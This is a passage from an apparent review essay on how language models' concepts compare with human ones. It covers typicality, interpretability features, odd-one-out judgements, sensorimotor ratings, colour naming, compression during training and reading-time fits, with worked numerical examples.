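AlphaZero also supplied only the moves for the teaching, while people extracted the concepts, filtered them and chose the puzzles. Its calculations can be used to answer some what-if questions, such as whether the queen sacrifice would work if Black's pawn had not moved. But the resulting explanation is about weakened kings and advanced pawns, which chess players have discussed for centuries. It doesn't explain what that puzzle has in common with the others in AlphaZero's representation. So the experiment is fairly good evidence that people can learn to act on an unfamiliar concept, but much weaker evidence that they can explain anything with it.

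*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) used a proper comparison group and had more success with explanation. Some groups of people could learn a task from machine players, whose strategy involved deliberately accepting losses, while other groups could learn only from people. The groups with machine teachers earned more. They still did better four generations later, when participants were learning from other people and the machines influenced them only indirectly. The researchers also counted how many participants could put the strategy into words. This was easier partly because "accept some losses" is simple to say in English, unlike the concepts taught to the grandmasters.

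## Is fine-grained human structure missing from models, or missed by the measurements?

It isn't clear how much language models' concepts differ from ours. The main evidence of a difference comes from Shani and colleagues, who found a weak correlation between people's typicality ratings and the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each item and its category's name. This could be because models have little information about which items people consider typical, or because they have it in a form that cosine similarity doesn't detect.

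Suppose a model represents each word with only two numbers. The first measures how typical a bird the animal is, and the second measures the formality of the writing the word tends to appear in. For the word "bird", both numbers are 1.

| Word | Typicality | Formality | Cosine similarity to "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 4 | 3 | 0.99 |
| Sparrow | 3 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Owl | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Penguin | 1 | 2 | 0.95 |

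This model encodes typicality perfectly, yet the Spearman correlation between typicality and cosine similarity is exactly zero. This is because cosine similarity also depends on formality, which changes the ranking here.

Real embeddings have no column labelled "typicality", so researchers look for a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers that tracks it. They choose the weights that best match people's typicality ratings for some words, then check whether the same weights predict the ratings of other words. This check is essential because an embedding can have thousands of numbers, and some weighted sum of them will usually fit fifty ratings perfectly even if the ratings are random.

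Models might also work out typicality only when a task requires it, as Barsalou thinks people do, instead of storing it in the embeddings of single words. A low correlation between embeddings and typicality therefore needs checking against features inside the network and models' behavior.

### Features inside the network

A network's activity at a given layer is a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely means anything recognisable. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite this list as a combination of a few items from a much longer menu. If $x$ is the activity, the autoencoder computes

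$$F(x)=\tau\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x}=W_dF(x)+b_d.$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ so that $\hat{x}$ is as close as possible to $x$, while $\tau$ sets most entries of $F(x)$ to zero. The nonzero entries are the active features. Researchers can often tell what an individual feature responds to, so features might reveal typicality that the raw activity mixes with other information.

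Bolik and colleagues tested this on eight models. They put each word into the sentence "This is a ___." and listed the features active on the word. They measured the similarity of two words as the number of features active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. For example, if 60 features are active on "robin", 50 on "bird" and 30 on both, the similarity is 30/80, or about 0.38.

They then repeated the category test. These are the AMI scores at each model's best layer, with a range where they tried several autoencoders:

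| Model | Raw activity | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.38–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.39–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.37–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.36–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.27–0.44 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Features matched human categories less well than raw activity in 31 of 35 comparisons. The four exceptions were all in the larger Gemma models. Bolik and colleagues had six autoencoders for each of those models, and so six chances at a high score.

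The category scores in the original study are inconsistent. In the rerun, static embeddings scored only 0.06 to 0.12, which is closer to the figures in Shani and colleagues' appendix than to the much higher average in their main text. Bolik and colleagues used a different clustering algorithm and mostly different models, so this isn't a direct check. But the low scores suggest that the broad match with human categories is mainly a property of contextual embeddings.

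As with the embeddings, the correlation between people's typicality ratings and the features an item shared with its category's name was close to zero in most categories. Crimes were an exception. With static embeddings, the correlation was strongly negative for many models and strongly positive for Llama 3.1 8B. The rankings based on features were much closer to those based on the model's raw activity than to people's.

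This makes it somewhat less likely that typicality was present but mixed with other information. But the test measures only whether a feature is active, not how strongly, which is a serious drawback because typicality is a matter of degree. A "bird" feature with a strength of 9 for robins and 2 for penguins would separate them well, but the test would count it as active for both.

The sets of active features are also unstable. When Bolik and colleagues added between one and five adjectives to nouns, typically 20% to 60% of the noun's features switched off, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. The number of features that "robin" shares with "bird" can therefore only be a rough guide to how the model relates the two.

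Even a clear feature might not affect a model's output. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found features in two Gemma 3 models related to how people ground abstract concepts in bodily, emotional and social experience. But when 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts, the paper found a large and consistent gap between the models and people in this kind of grounding.

### Asking models about typicality

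Researchers can test behaviour without seeing inside a model, so they can include the closed models that embedding studies have to leave out. Asking a model for typicality ratings, with the instructions Rosch gave her students, would give the closest comparison with the human data. Shani and colleagues used only embeddings, so we can't infer from their correlations how the same models would rate typicality if asked.

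*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) reports a less direct test, in Italian. People had listed examples of everyday categories, and the researchers paired examples that came readily to people with ones that didn't. They put each example into a sentence of the form "X is a type of Y" and measured the sentence's perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the words lower probability. The model got a pair right if the sentence with the readier example had the lower perplexity.

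Models did better when the two examples differed more in how readily people produced them. From the pairs with the smallest difference to those with the largest, accuracy rose by almost 20% for Llama 3.1 70B, the best model, and by about 30% on average. We would expect this if models have graded information about typicality. However, some of the success may come from word frequency, because people list common words more readily and rare words tend to make any sentence more surprising.

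Direct ratings would avoid much of this problem, and models can follow human rankings when asked for them, as they did when rating which properties are characteristic of a kind. But matching people's ratings doesn't guarantee a match in how things relate to each other. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models rated 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether each sentence was sarcastic. The models' average ratings correlated well with people's, but the similarities between sentences calculated from those ratings agreed less well, particularly for idioms and slang. Similarly, a model could rate birds such as robins and penguins much as people do, while its ratings still imply different similarities between the birds.

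### Choosing the odd one out

Another way to study concepts is to show someone three objects and ask which is least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), by the team that built the largest collection of these judgements, explains that the third object provides a context for comparing the other two. If you see a tomato, milk and a table, the tomato and milk go together as food. If wine replaces the table, you may well pair the milk with the wine instead. The task can therefore show which similarities matter in which contexts. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), the collection now has 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people, covering 1,854 objects.

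Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million judgements about the same number of objects from models. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, identify the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are both old by now. From the judgements, Du and colleagues worked out a list of numbers for each object, none of them negative and most of them close to zero. If $x_i$, $x_j$ and $x_k$ are the lists for three objects, the usual form of this method predicts that the chance of $k$ being the odd one out is

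$$P(k\text{ is odd})=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}.$$

Suppose the numbers stand for food, drink and furniture. A tomato is (2, 0, 0), milk and wine are both (1, 2, 0), and a table is (0, 0, 2). Among the tomato, milk and table, the tomato and milk have a product of 2 and the other pairs have 0, so the table is the odd one out 79% of the time. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a product of 5 and the other pairs have 2, so the tomato is the odd one out 91% of the time. The context changes which numbers matter, even though each object's numbers stay the same.

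Du and colleagues found that 66 numbers per object were enough, and that people could interpret them. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the dimensions behind human judgements, which include "metallic or artificial", "food-related" and "animal-related", and simple visual ones such as "red" and "tubular". The models' dimensions also mix categories like animals with visual properties like fine-grained patterns. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical to them. Xinhua (2025) reports that models trained on images as well as text made choices more consistent with people's.

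This is good evidence that models have much richer information about objects than the typicality correlations might suggest. It is weaker evidence about typicality itself, because most sets of three objects only test broad distinctions. If 40 of the 1,854 objects were birds, only about one in 107,000 random sets of three would be all birds. That would be roughly 44 of the 4.7 million judgements, too few to show much directly about how models distinguish one bird from another.

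People also disagree with each other on this task, so no model can match all their choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts the highest achievable accuracy at about 68%, where guessing would get 33%. The researchers gave a language model descriptions of concepts and tested its internal representations rather than its answers. These representations fell short of the 68% limit and differed from human judgements on visual dimensions in particular.

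### Smells, textures and movements

If the missing detail is mostly sensory, asking models about it directly should reveal the gap. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Some scales measured emotion or imagery, such as how exciting a word is. Others measured how much people experience a thing through a particular sense or by moving a particular part of the body, such as how much they experience a flower through actions of the torso.

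Xu and colleagues measured how well each model agreed with individual people and compared this with how well people agreed with each other. The table counts the cases in which they found no sign that the model's agreement was lower.

| Type of scale | Number of scales | Cases with no detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, imagery and similar | 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 5 | 2 of 20 |

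GPT-4 accounts for all six successes on the senses and movement. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the correlation with people's ratings for vision rose from 0.27 with GPT-3.5 to 0.76 with GPT-4, but only from 0.38 to 0.58 for movements of the foot and leg. Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4 had learned from images, and the scales most closely related to vision improved the most.

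Learning from images is a plausible cause of this improvement, but OpenAI has published little about how else the two models differ. Google's Gemini had also learned from images and still had a detectable gap on all 11 scales for the senses and movement, so learning from images isn't enough on its own to close the gap.

The size of the sensory gap also depends on how researchers measure it. Xu and colleagues used the ratings to work out which words are similar. For example, "pasta" should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses". By this measure, the OpenAI models did almost as well on the senses as on emotion and imagery, but much worse on movement. Google's models did much worse on both the senses and movement.

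The failure on movement is better evidence of missing information than a low cosine similarity is, because the models did badly even when asked directly. This failure fits Lake and Murphy's argument that text leaves out much of what people learn by seeing and acting. But these models are several generations old, and the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 shows that such gaps can shrink quickly.

### Too little variety

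When asked to name a member of a category, models err in the opposite direction, giving the same few answers far more often than people do. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." and repeated most of them eight times. For 20 of the categories, he compared the models' answers with the first answers of American students who, around 2004, had listed as many examples as they could.

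| Answer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, for a tree | 31% | 95% |
| Orange, for a fruit | 14% | 0.4% |
| Tomato, for a vegetable | 11% | 0.2% |
| United States, for a country | 66% | 0.2% |
| Most common answer, average of 20 categories | 36% | 69% |

The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. The main exception was countries, where most of the students named their own country. Repeated answers from the same model don't explain the difference. When Parikh gave each model one vote in the 14 categories with full human data, the most common answer got 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of people's.

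Typicality doesn't fully explain which category members the models name. The models' top answer matched people's in only five of those 14 categories. "Orange" was almost never a model's answer, although Shani and colleagues give it as an example of a prototypical fruit in Rosch's 1975 ratings. Word frequency doesn't fully explain the answers either. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers, while "carrot" made up 92%.

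Low variety in a model's answers doesn't show that it fails to represent typicality either. Suppose a model gives oak a probability of 40%, maple 30%, pine 20% and willow 10%. Raising each probability to the tenth power and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives oak about 95%, maple about 5% and the others almost nothing. The order of the trees stays the same, and so does its Spearman correlation with people's typicality ratings, but nearly all the variety is gone. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, changes the probabilities in this way.

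Parikh found something similar when he compared OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, before and after developers fine-tuned it on example answers. Among the half-dozen or so answers most popular across all the models, both versions ranked the overall favourite first in 68% of categories. But when asked for an answer, the base version gave the favourite 23% of the time and the fine-tuned version 54%. Some of that increase comes from learning to answer the question at all. Still, the base version already preferred the popular answers, and fine-tuning made it give them more consistently.

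Asking models for something unusual makes their answers only a little more varied. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian", and three fruits accounted for 84%.

Models also show less variety than people in longer answers. Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026), in *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared lists of animals from 82 people with lists from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. To encourage variety, they told the models to pretend to be people in 30 different occupations and tried eight temperatures. They measured how far apart in meaning consecutive animals were, how unpredictable those distances were and how widely the animals in each list spread overall. People scored higher than all three models on every measure.

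At some temperatures a model matched people on one measure, but no temperature produced a match on all three. GPT-4o's lists were more tightly grouped than people's at every temperature. However, the researchers measured the distances between animals with another model's embeddings. If embeddings poorly reflect how people relate animals, they are also a poor way to compare people's lists with a model's. The researchers repeated the analysis with other embeddings, but this helps only if those embeddings don't share the same faults. They also tested only one category, and earlier studies had led them to expect more dispersed lists from models.

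### What the different kinds of evidence can show

A model's success is more informative than its failure. If a model makes graded judgements that word frequency can't explain, it must have the information it needs or be able to work it out, even if its embeddings don't show it. If it fails to make such judgements, the information might be missing, or fine-tuning might have made the model less likely to express it.

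| Evidence | If it matches people | If it doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | The information is present, but the model may not use it | The information may be there in another form, or the model may work it out later |
| Extracted features | The information is present in a form researchers can pick out | The autoencoder or the way of comparing features may have missed it |
| Judgements and ratings | The model can produce the information when asked | The information may be missing, or the prompt may not have drawn it out |
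| Freely chosen answers | The model's habits resemble people's | The model may know the alternatives but rarely choose them |

The weak embedding correlations for typicality are real, but they are poor evidence that models lack the information. The Italian results suggest that models have at least some of it, though better controls for word frequency could change that conclusion. The case for missing information is stronger for bodily movement, where the models Xu and colleagues tested also gave poor answers. To test whether a model uses the information found inside it, researchers would have to change a feature, for example by strengthening the one that separates robins from penguins, and see whether the model's judgements about birds also change.

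## Does training on next-token prediction move models toward human concepts?

Before training, a language model's weights are random numbers and its embeddings don't group words in any useful way. After training, the embeddings for "robin" and "penguin" are much closer to each other than to the one for "chair". Compression itself might cause this. If human categories are an efficient way to summarise the world, any system that learns to predict the world with limited resources might arrive at similar ones. Or models might pick up the categories from their data, since people wrote the text and tend to mention related things together. Developers might also add human-like structure later, when they train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

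These explanations lead to different predictions. If compression is enough to produce human-like concepts, a system trained only on video should develop them too. If models get their categories from human writing, that system might not. If human-like concepts come from later training, base models should have few of them.

### Categories appear early in training

Shani and colleagues tested 57 published copies of the open model OLMo-7B, saved at points from about 4 billion to 2.5 trillion tokens into training. Agreement with human categories, measured by AMI, rose from almost zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. The model reached 80% of its final agreement in the first tenth of training.

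After that, agreement rose slowly while what Shani and colleagues call semantic processing moved from layer 29 to layer 23, nearer the middle of the network. Only the amount of training changed, so this is good evidence that next-token prediction on human text produces broad human-like categories.

Shani and colleagues also infer that training favours statistical compression over semantic richness from the start. This is harder to support because none of their measures shows whether the model was getting better or worse at telling typical birds from atypical ones. They tracked category agreement, how selectively the model attended to earlier tokens, roughly how many dimensions its representations used, and the score $\mathcal{L}$.

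### How closely models approach the limit of compression

The score $\mathcal{L}$ depends on clusters that researchers impose on the embeddings. Conklin and colleagues instead estimated how much information a model's own layers retain. Their measure of complexity is how much a layer's activity reveals about the text so far. Expressivity is how much it reveals about the text that follows. They estimated complexity as follows:

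1. Run 10,000 samples of web text through the model and record the direction of its activity at each token.
2. Choose random reference directions, and assign each recorded direction mostly to the references closest to it.
3. Calculate how evenly the activity spreads over the references. This is its entropy, $H(Z)$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat the calculation using only tokens that have the same preceding text, and see how far the entropy falls.

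If $X$ is the preceding text and $Z$ is the activity, complexity is

$$I(X;Z)=H(Z)-\sum_x P(x)\,H(Z\mid X=x).$$

Expressivity, $I(Y;Z)$, uses the following text $Y$ instead. Longer passages rarely repeat exactly, so the calculation uses runs of one to four tokens.

Suppose the entropy is 0.8 overall, and averages 0.3 among tokens with the same preceding text and 0.4 among tokens with the same following text. Complexity is then 0.5 and expressivity is 0.4. The ratio of expressivity to complexity is 0.8, so the model retains some information about the past that doesn't help predict what comes next. The ratio can be at most 1, which would mean that all the information the model retains about the past helps with that prediction.

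Conklin and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2, a later family than the one Shani and colleagues studied. In the versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, expressivity rose first. Once their predictions had almost stopped improving, these models began to discard information about the input and moved toward the limit. Expressivity also rose first in the version with 1 billion parameters, but that model then fluctuated and drifted slowly away from the limit.

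The limit is simplified and looser than the true information bottleneck. For runs of several tokens, the preceding and following text also have very similar statistics, so information about one tends to be information about the other. This similarity alone may push the ratio toward 1.

More importantly, the relevance variable in this limit is the text that comes next, so a model could reach the limit with categories that no person would recognise. The predictor that read the market trader's records would get closer to the limit by forgetting which mushrooms had rings. Conklin and colleagues also found that open models from several families finish training near the same point on the limit, but two models can retain the same amount of information about different things.

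### What word co-occurrence can explain

A simpler explanation for human-like categories starts with which words people use together. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, use the tree of kinds in WordNet, where a bird is an animal and an animal is an organism. Words that are close together in this tree also tend to appear close together in text. They measured this with

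$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other and $P_iP_j$ is how often they would by chance. If two words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, $M_{ij}$ is 0. If they do so twice as often, it is 2/3.

Word2Vec embeddings approximately record the strongest patterns in this table, called its leading eigenvectors. Nava and Wyart proved that if $M_{ij}$ is positive and falls steadily with distance in the tree, the strongest patterns separate the large branches and weaker ones separate the small branches.

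A made-up table with four words shows why:

| | Bird | Fish | Flower | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fish | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Flower | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Tree | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Give the animals +1 and the plants −1, then multiply each row by these values and add up. Bird gets 4 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 4, fish also gets 4, and the plants get −4. The pattern comes back unchanged but four times as large, so its strength is 4. The same calculation gives these strengths:

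| Pattern | Strength |
|---|---|
| All four words alike | 8 |
| Animals against plants | 4 |
| Bird against fish | 2 |
| Flower against tree | 2 |

The contrast between animals and plants is stronger than the contrast between birds and fish because "bird" appears with "fish" more often than with "flower". If an embedding had room for only the two strongest patterns, it would separate animals from plants but give birds and fish the same vector. A shortage of space therefore removes fine distinctions first. Real embeddings have room for thousands of patterns but must also fit a much larger vocabulary, so it isn't clear how many fine distinctions they lose this way.

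Nava and Wyart tested the theory on many WordNet trees of 15 words each, leaving out ambiguous words. In both Word2Vec and Gemma 2B, the main patterns matched the predicted ones far better than when the words were in random order. For Gemma, they tested the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token, although the proof covers only embeddings like Word2Vec's.

A related regularity appears in Gemma, where the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal" is nearly at right angles to the vector for "animal". Other researchers had explained this by its function, since it could let the model switch from a bird to a fish while still representing an animal. Nava and Wyart got the same near-right angles from co-occurrence alone. They conclude that this kind of organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

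This strongly supports the idea that broad categories come from human-written data, but it does little to explain typicality. The tree shows that robins and penguins are both birds but not which is the better example, and the theory treats any co-occurrence that the tree doesn't explain as noise.

### Naming colours

Colour allows a more direct comparison with people, because researchers know how speakers of over a hundred languages name the same colours and how close those vocabularies come to the limit of efficiency. Imel and Zaslavsky asked 39 models to name the 330 colours of the World Color Survey, one at a time, using 14 English colour words. They gave each colour as red, green and blue values, and also showed some models a coloured square.

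Gemini 2.0 and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B came close to naming colours the way English speakers do. Larger, instruction-tuned models generally did better, but the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B did poorly. Many base models produced no coherent categories. A few models used categories that differed from those of English but resembled those of other languages. For example, the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 32B grouped colours rather like speakers of Mayoruna, an Amazonian language.

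Showing the larger models the colours didn't help, and sometimes made their results worse. Imel and Zaslavsky also gave the four best models the same colours in CIELAB coordinates, which reflect how similar colours look to people, and all four did much worse. Web pages often put red, green and blue codes next to colour names, so the models may have learned which codes go with which words without learning much about how colours look.

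To see when this ability develops, Imel and Zaslavsky tested copies of OLMo 2 32B saved during training, with a hint in the prompt that the numbers were colour codes. Agreement with English rose only slightly during the main stage of pretraining, which used up to 6 trillion tokens, then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of a second stage.

The main text describes this second stage as instruction tuning, but the appendix shows it was further pretraining on selected text, including academic writing and examples of instructions. The model was still learning to predict text, and its developers had not yet trained it on people's preferences, so preference training can't have caused this jump. A thousand steps is also a short time to learn about colours, and I suspect the jump reflects a change in how well the model answers questions.

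 The model may have known the colours already and only then learned to respond to the question.

### Relearning invented words

A model that names colours like an English speaker might just be repeating what it has read. To rule this out, Imel and Zaslavsky took the experiment in which people had passed made-up colour words down a chain and repeated it with models. Each chain began with random pairings of colours and invented words such as "tovo" and "feglu", with six examples per word, and ran for up to 13 generations. The prompts gave the colours as numbers, described these only as "features", and never mentioned colour.

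All four large instruction-tuned models in this experiment moved toward the limit of efficiency, mostly within about four generations. Gemini 2.0's final vocabularies varied in complexity as much as those of human languages, while those of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B were simpler. With four smaller models, 19 of 20 chains collapsed to a single word for everything. A one-word vocabulary still counts as perfectly efficient, as it did in the human chains.

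Imel and Zaslavsky also compared the models with a simple program that gives each colour the same label as the most similar example. In the hardest version, with 14 words, Gemini's vocabularies were more efficient and more like human ones than the program's, but the other three models did worse than the program. Those three did not reliably recall the 84 examples, so their poor results may be due more to memory than to how they categorise colours.

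The researchers conclude that the models have a human-like bias toward efficient categories and aren't just copying their training data. But Gemini could have recognised the numbers as colour codes and used the colour words it already knew. A smaller test partly addresses this by having Gemini label pictures of circles like those that people had learned to name. Its categories became more compact over the generations, although the researchers didn't measure how efficient the categories were. They say the origin of the bias is unclear. All the models in the main experiment had been instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show whether pretraining or later training produced the bias.

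### What predicts human-like similarity judgements

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for the features of models that go with human-like judgements. They asked 77 open models which of two things is more like a third, for example whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. Each model answered 35,000 such questions about 128 objects. The researchers turned the answers into a map with 30 dimensions, then rotated, stretched and shifted it to fit a similar map based on people's judgements. Their score was

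$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{squared error that remains}}{\text{total spread of the human map}}.$$

Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a high score. Larger models and models with more training data also scored higher, with correlations of 0.45 for parameters and 0.33 for training tokens. In an analysis of all the features together, neither model size nor the amount of training data made a clear difference, but models with wider layers and longer context windows still did better. Models trained on images did not score higher, though there were few of them. The results were similar for 213 emotion words.

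A few developers had published copies of their models from each stage of later training, which gives a closer look at what instruction tuning does:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Effect on agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Rose |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of answers, one of which people preferred | Rose |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Rewards for answers that a program can check | Changed little |

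Agreement rose when models learned from example answers, so training on preferences can't be the whole explanation. Greater compression is also an unlikely explanation, because Conklin and colleagues found that later training can increase the information a model holds about which answers people prefer while barely changing the model's complexity.

Base models may also score badly because they are bad at answering questions. If a model represents lions as more like cats than cars but often continues the prompt with something irrelevant, the map built from its answers will be full of errors. The results for fastText, an older method similar to Word2Vec, fit this explanation. Studdiford and colleagues used its vectors directly instead of asking it questions, and it scored notably well without instruction tuning. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored lower than some much weaker open models, so general ability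 doesn't guarantee human-like judgements. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

### Do all good models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", that models become more alike as they improve because they are all approaching the same representation of reality, whether they learn from text, images or sound. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to people. If brains share this representation too, models should also become more like brains as they improve.

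Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 1,024 images and their captions. For each pair, they found the ten images that a vision model placed closest to the image and the ten captions that a language model placed closest to the caption. The score is the fraction of those ten images whose captions are also among the ten captions. For example, if an image of a robin and its caption have two neighbours in common, the score is 0.2. Better language models had higher scores when paired with vision models.

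*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more images. The average score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Two models of the same type, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, so two models can easily agree. In a large one, a vision model might match the photograph to a car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car.

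When Koepke and colleagues let the lists grow to 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently, much as Shani and colleagues found for language models and people. They still agree on some of the detail. Within single categories of photographs, vision and language models' rankings of image similarity agreed 77–85% as much as those of different vision models.

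The trend toward greater agreement has also weakened. When Koepke and colleagues added recent language models and measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement with vision models levelled off as ability increased. Base models showed the same pattern, so later training doesn't explain it.

Other tests are more favourable to the hypothesis. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that what vision and language models share also reflects human judgements. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines how representations affect what a model does. The researchers took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to the representation of part of an image in a second model, which handles both images and text. This changed which object the second model reported seeing there, so the two models must use the vector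 in similar ways, although the second model had also learned from text.

Some of the agreement between language models comes from their shared design. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained models with random weights had a similarity to each other of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. But OLMo-7B had almost no agreement with people at the start of its training, so shared design can't explain why models agree with people.

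The comparison with vision models is the best available test of whether models need human writing to learn human-like categories. DINOv2, the main vision model in the study, learned from images without captions, yet it shares broad categories with language models. That suggests the categories partly reflect how things in the world differ. But people chose what to photograph, and they usually photograph things they have names for.

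### Better predictors can be less like human readers

Reading times are evidence that training doesn't make models steadily more like people. Readers slow down at words they don't expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is to a model by its surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. If training made a model's predictions steadily more like a reader's, the models that predict text best should also best predict where readers slow down.

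In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...*, however, Oh and Schuler (2022) found that across five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models, the better a model predicted text, the worse its surprisal predicted reading times. Surprisal from the larger models underpredicted how long people took to read names. Oh and Schuler attribute this to the models having memorised a lot of text. If a politician's full name appeared thousands of times in the training data, a model will give the surname a high probability after the first name, but a reader who has never heard of the politician may well pause.

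In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues replied that these studies looked only at a model's final layer. They extracted next-word predictions from every layer of 21 models by treating each layer's activity as if it were the final layer's. Some inner layers of large models predicted reading times at least as well as small models did.

The best layer depended on the task. In self-paced reading, people press a button to see each new word. In the Maze task, they choose which of two words continues the sentence, which takes longer. The table shows how much surprisal from different layers improved predictions of people's times for the same stories, with higher numbers meaning a greater improvement:

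| Layers | Self-paced reading | Maze task |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Second fifth | 23.8 | 4.3 |
| Third fifth | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| Fourth fifth | 13.4 | 18.2 |
| Last fifth | 7.1 | 31.8 |

Early layers fit the quick responses better and late layers fit the slow ones better, perhaps because people's quick responses also depend on less processing. There are some exceptions, and *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes later work in which deep layers better predicted difficulty with complicated syntax.

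*The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) points out that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer on the same data they used to evaluate it. This probably favours large models, which have more layers to choose from. Riccio and Maturo tested their own measure on held-out data and found that people take longer to read words whose surprisal keeps changing until late in the network, even when the final surprisal is the same. The effect was small and varied between reading datasets, but it supports the idea that a model's inner layers hold information about human reading that its output lacks.

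These studies show that a model can get better at compressing text while its final predictions become less like a reader's. They don't show that larger models have less human-like categories, because reading times measure expectations about words rather than concepts. The studies also used models from 2023 or earlier.

### Telling the causes apart

Comparing the two studies of training gives some evidence against compression as the main cause of models' agreement with human categories. OLMo-7B reached most of its agreement in the first tenth of training, whereas OLMo 2 7B spent most of its training slowly discarding information. If the two models develop similarly, the categories appear before most of the compression happens. Results from smaller models also suggest that compression is not the main cause. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 never approached the limit, but Shani and colleagues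 found that small models match human categories in English about as well as large ones do.

This evidence concerns only representation compression, the loss of information inside the network. Every language model here learned to predict text written by people, so the evidence doesn't separate the effect of prediction from the effect of human writing. The co-occurrence results suggest that broad categories come from human writing, though the vision models suggest that some of the same structure can be learned without it. Later training seems mainly to bring out in models' output what they have already learned, since Word2Vec and fastText do well without it.

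None of these results shows that next-token prediction moves models toward human judgements of typicality. Word2Vec's embeddings match those judgements better than those of much larger and more capable decoders. Researchers could investigate further with fairly little compute by measuring typicality, category agreement and compression in the same checkpoints of the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. If the smaller model matched people as well as the larger one without compressing its representations, then compression probably isn't what makes a model's categories human-like.

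## Does human-like structure improve what a system can do?

Next-token prediction may move models only part of the way toward human concepts, but that limits them only if moving further would make them better at something. Some researchers have looked for correlations between the internal structure of existing models and their performance. Others have changed a model's structure and measured the effect on its performance, which gives better evidence as long as nothing else that affects performance changes too.

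### Compression and benchmark scores

Shani and colleagues' score $\mathcal{L}$ is lower when clusters summarise a model's embeddings compactly and accurately. For 13 instruction-tuned models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, they compared $\mathcal{L}$ with results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Models with lower $\mathcal{L}$ tended to do slightly better on the exam, but chance could easily produce a correlation of this size (−0.20, p = 0.51). Shani and colleagues conclude that efficient compression does not predict capability.

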